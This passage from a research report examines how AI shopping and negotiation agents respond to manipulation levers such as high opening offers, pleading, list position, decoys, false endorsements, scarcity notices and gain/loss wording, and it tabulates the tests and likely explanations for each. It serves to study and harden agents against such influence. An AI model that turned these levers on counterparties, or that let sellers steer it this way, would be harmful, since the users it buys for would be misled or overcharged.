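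A seller's asking price differs from the numbers in this experiment because it can carry information and the buyer isn't choosing from nine answers. The number of options affected the results within the experiment too. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved in the expected direction for both low and high numbers on 66% of questions when it had nine options, but on 2% when it had two.

Earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which the paper summarizes, found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while unsure models were still swayed even when they were right. If the same holds in bargaining, a buyer with a firm estimate of the camera's value should be harder to move with a high opening offer.

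### What the tests support for each lever

The table lists the tests researchers have applied to each lever and the explanations the results best support. The last column shows where the evidence comes from another kind of task.

| Lever | Tests and remedies | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| High opening offer | Warnings, reasoning models, information about the other side, irrelevant numbers in factual questions | Weak bargaining, with some faulty input handling; a buyer may also infer quality from a high price |
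| Pleading and pressure | Scripts with fixed concessions, training by reinforcement | Mostly weak bargaining; few tests separate the words from the offers |
| Place in a list | Text list, instruction to ignore position, stated concern for price, shuffled order | Faulty input handling, which costs more when the user's trade-offs are unclear |
| First proposal | Training a seller to approach every buyer | Stopping too early, a form of weak bargaining; a rule that makes agents wait would be a more direct test |
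| Decoys and other added options | Fully stated qualifications, warnings, separate scoring of labels | Joint evaluation of the options; the evidence comes from hiring and text classification and leaves unstable preferences possible |
| Endorsements and popularity claims | User profiles, stated concern for price, text list, false claims on worse products | Missing preferences and inferences about quality, which become costly mistakes when the claims are false |
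| Scarcity notices | Price comparisons, several models and product types | Little effect to explain in most models |
| Gain and loss wording | Identical products at different prices, additional facts, reasoning models | The best case for unstable preferences, at least in GPT-4o, though the model may misread "returns" as evidence of a worse product |
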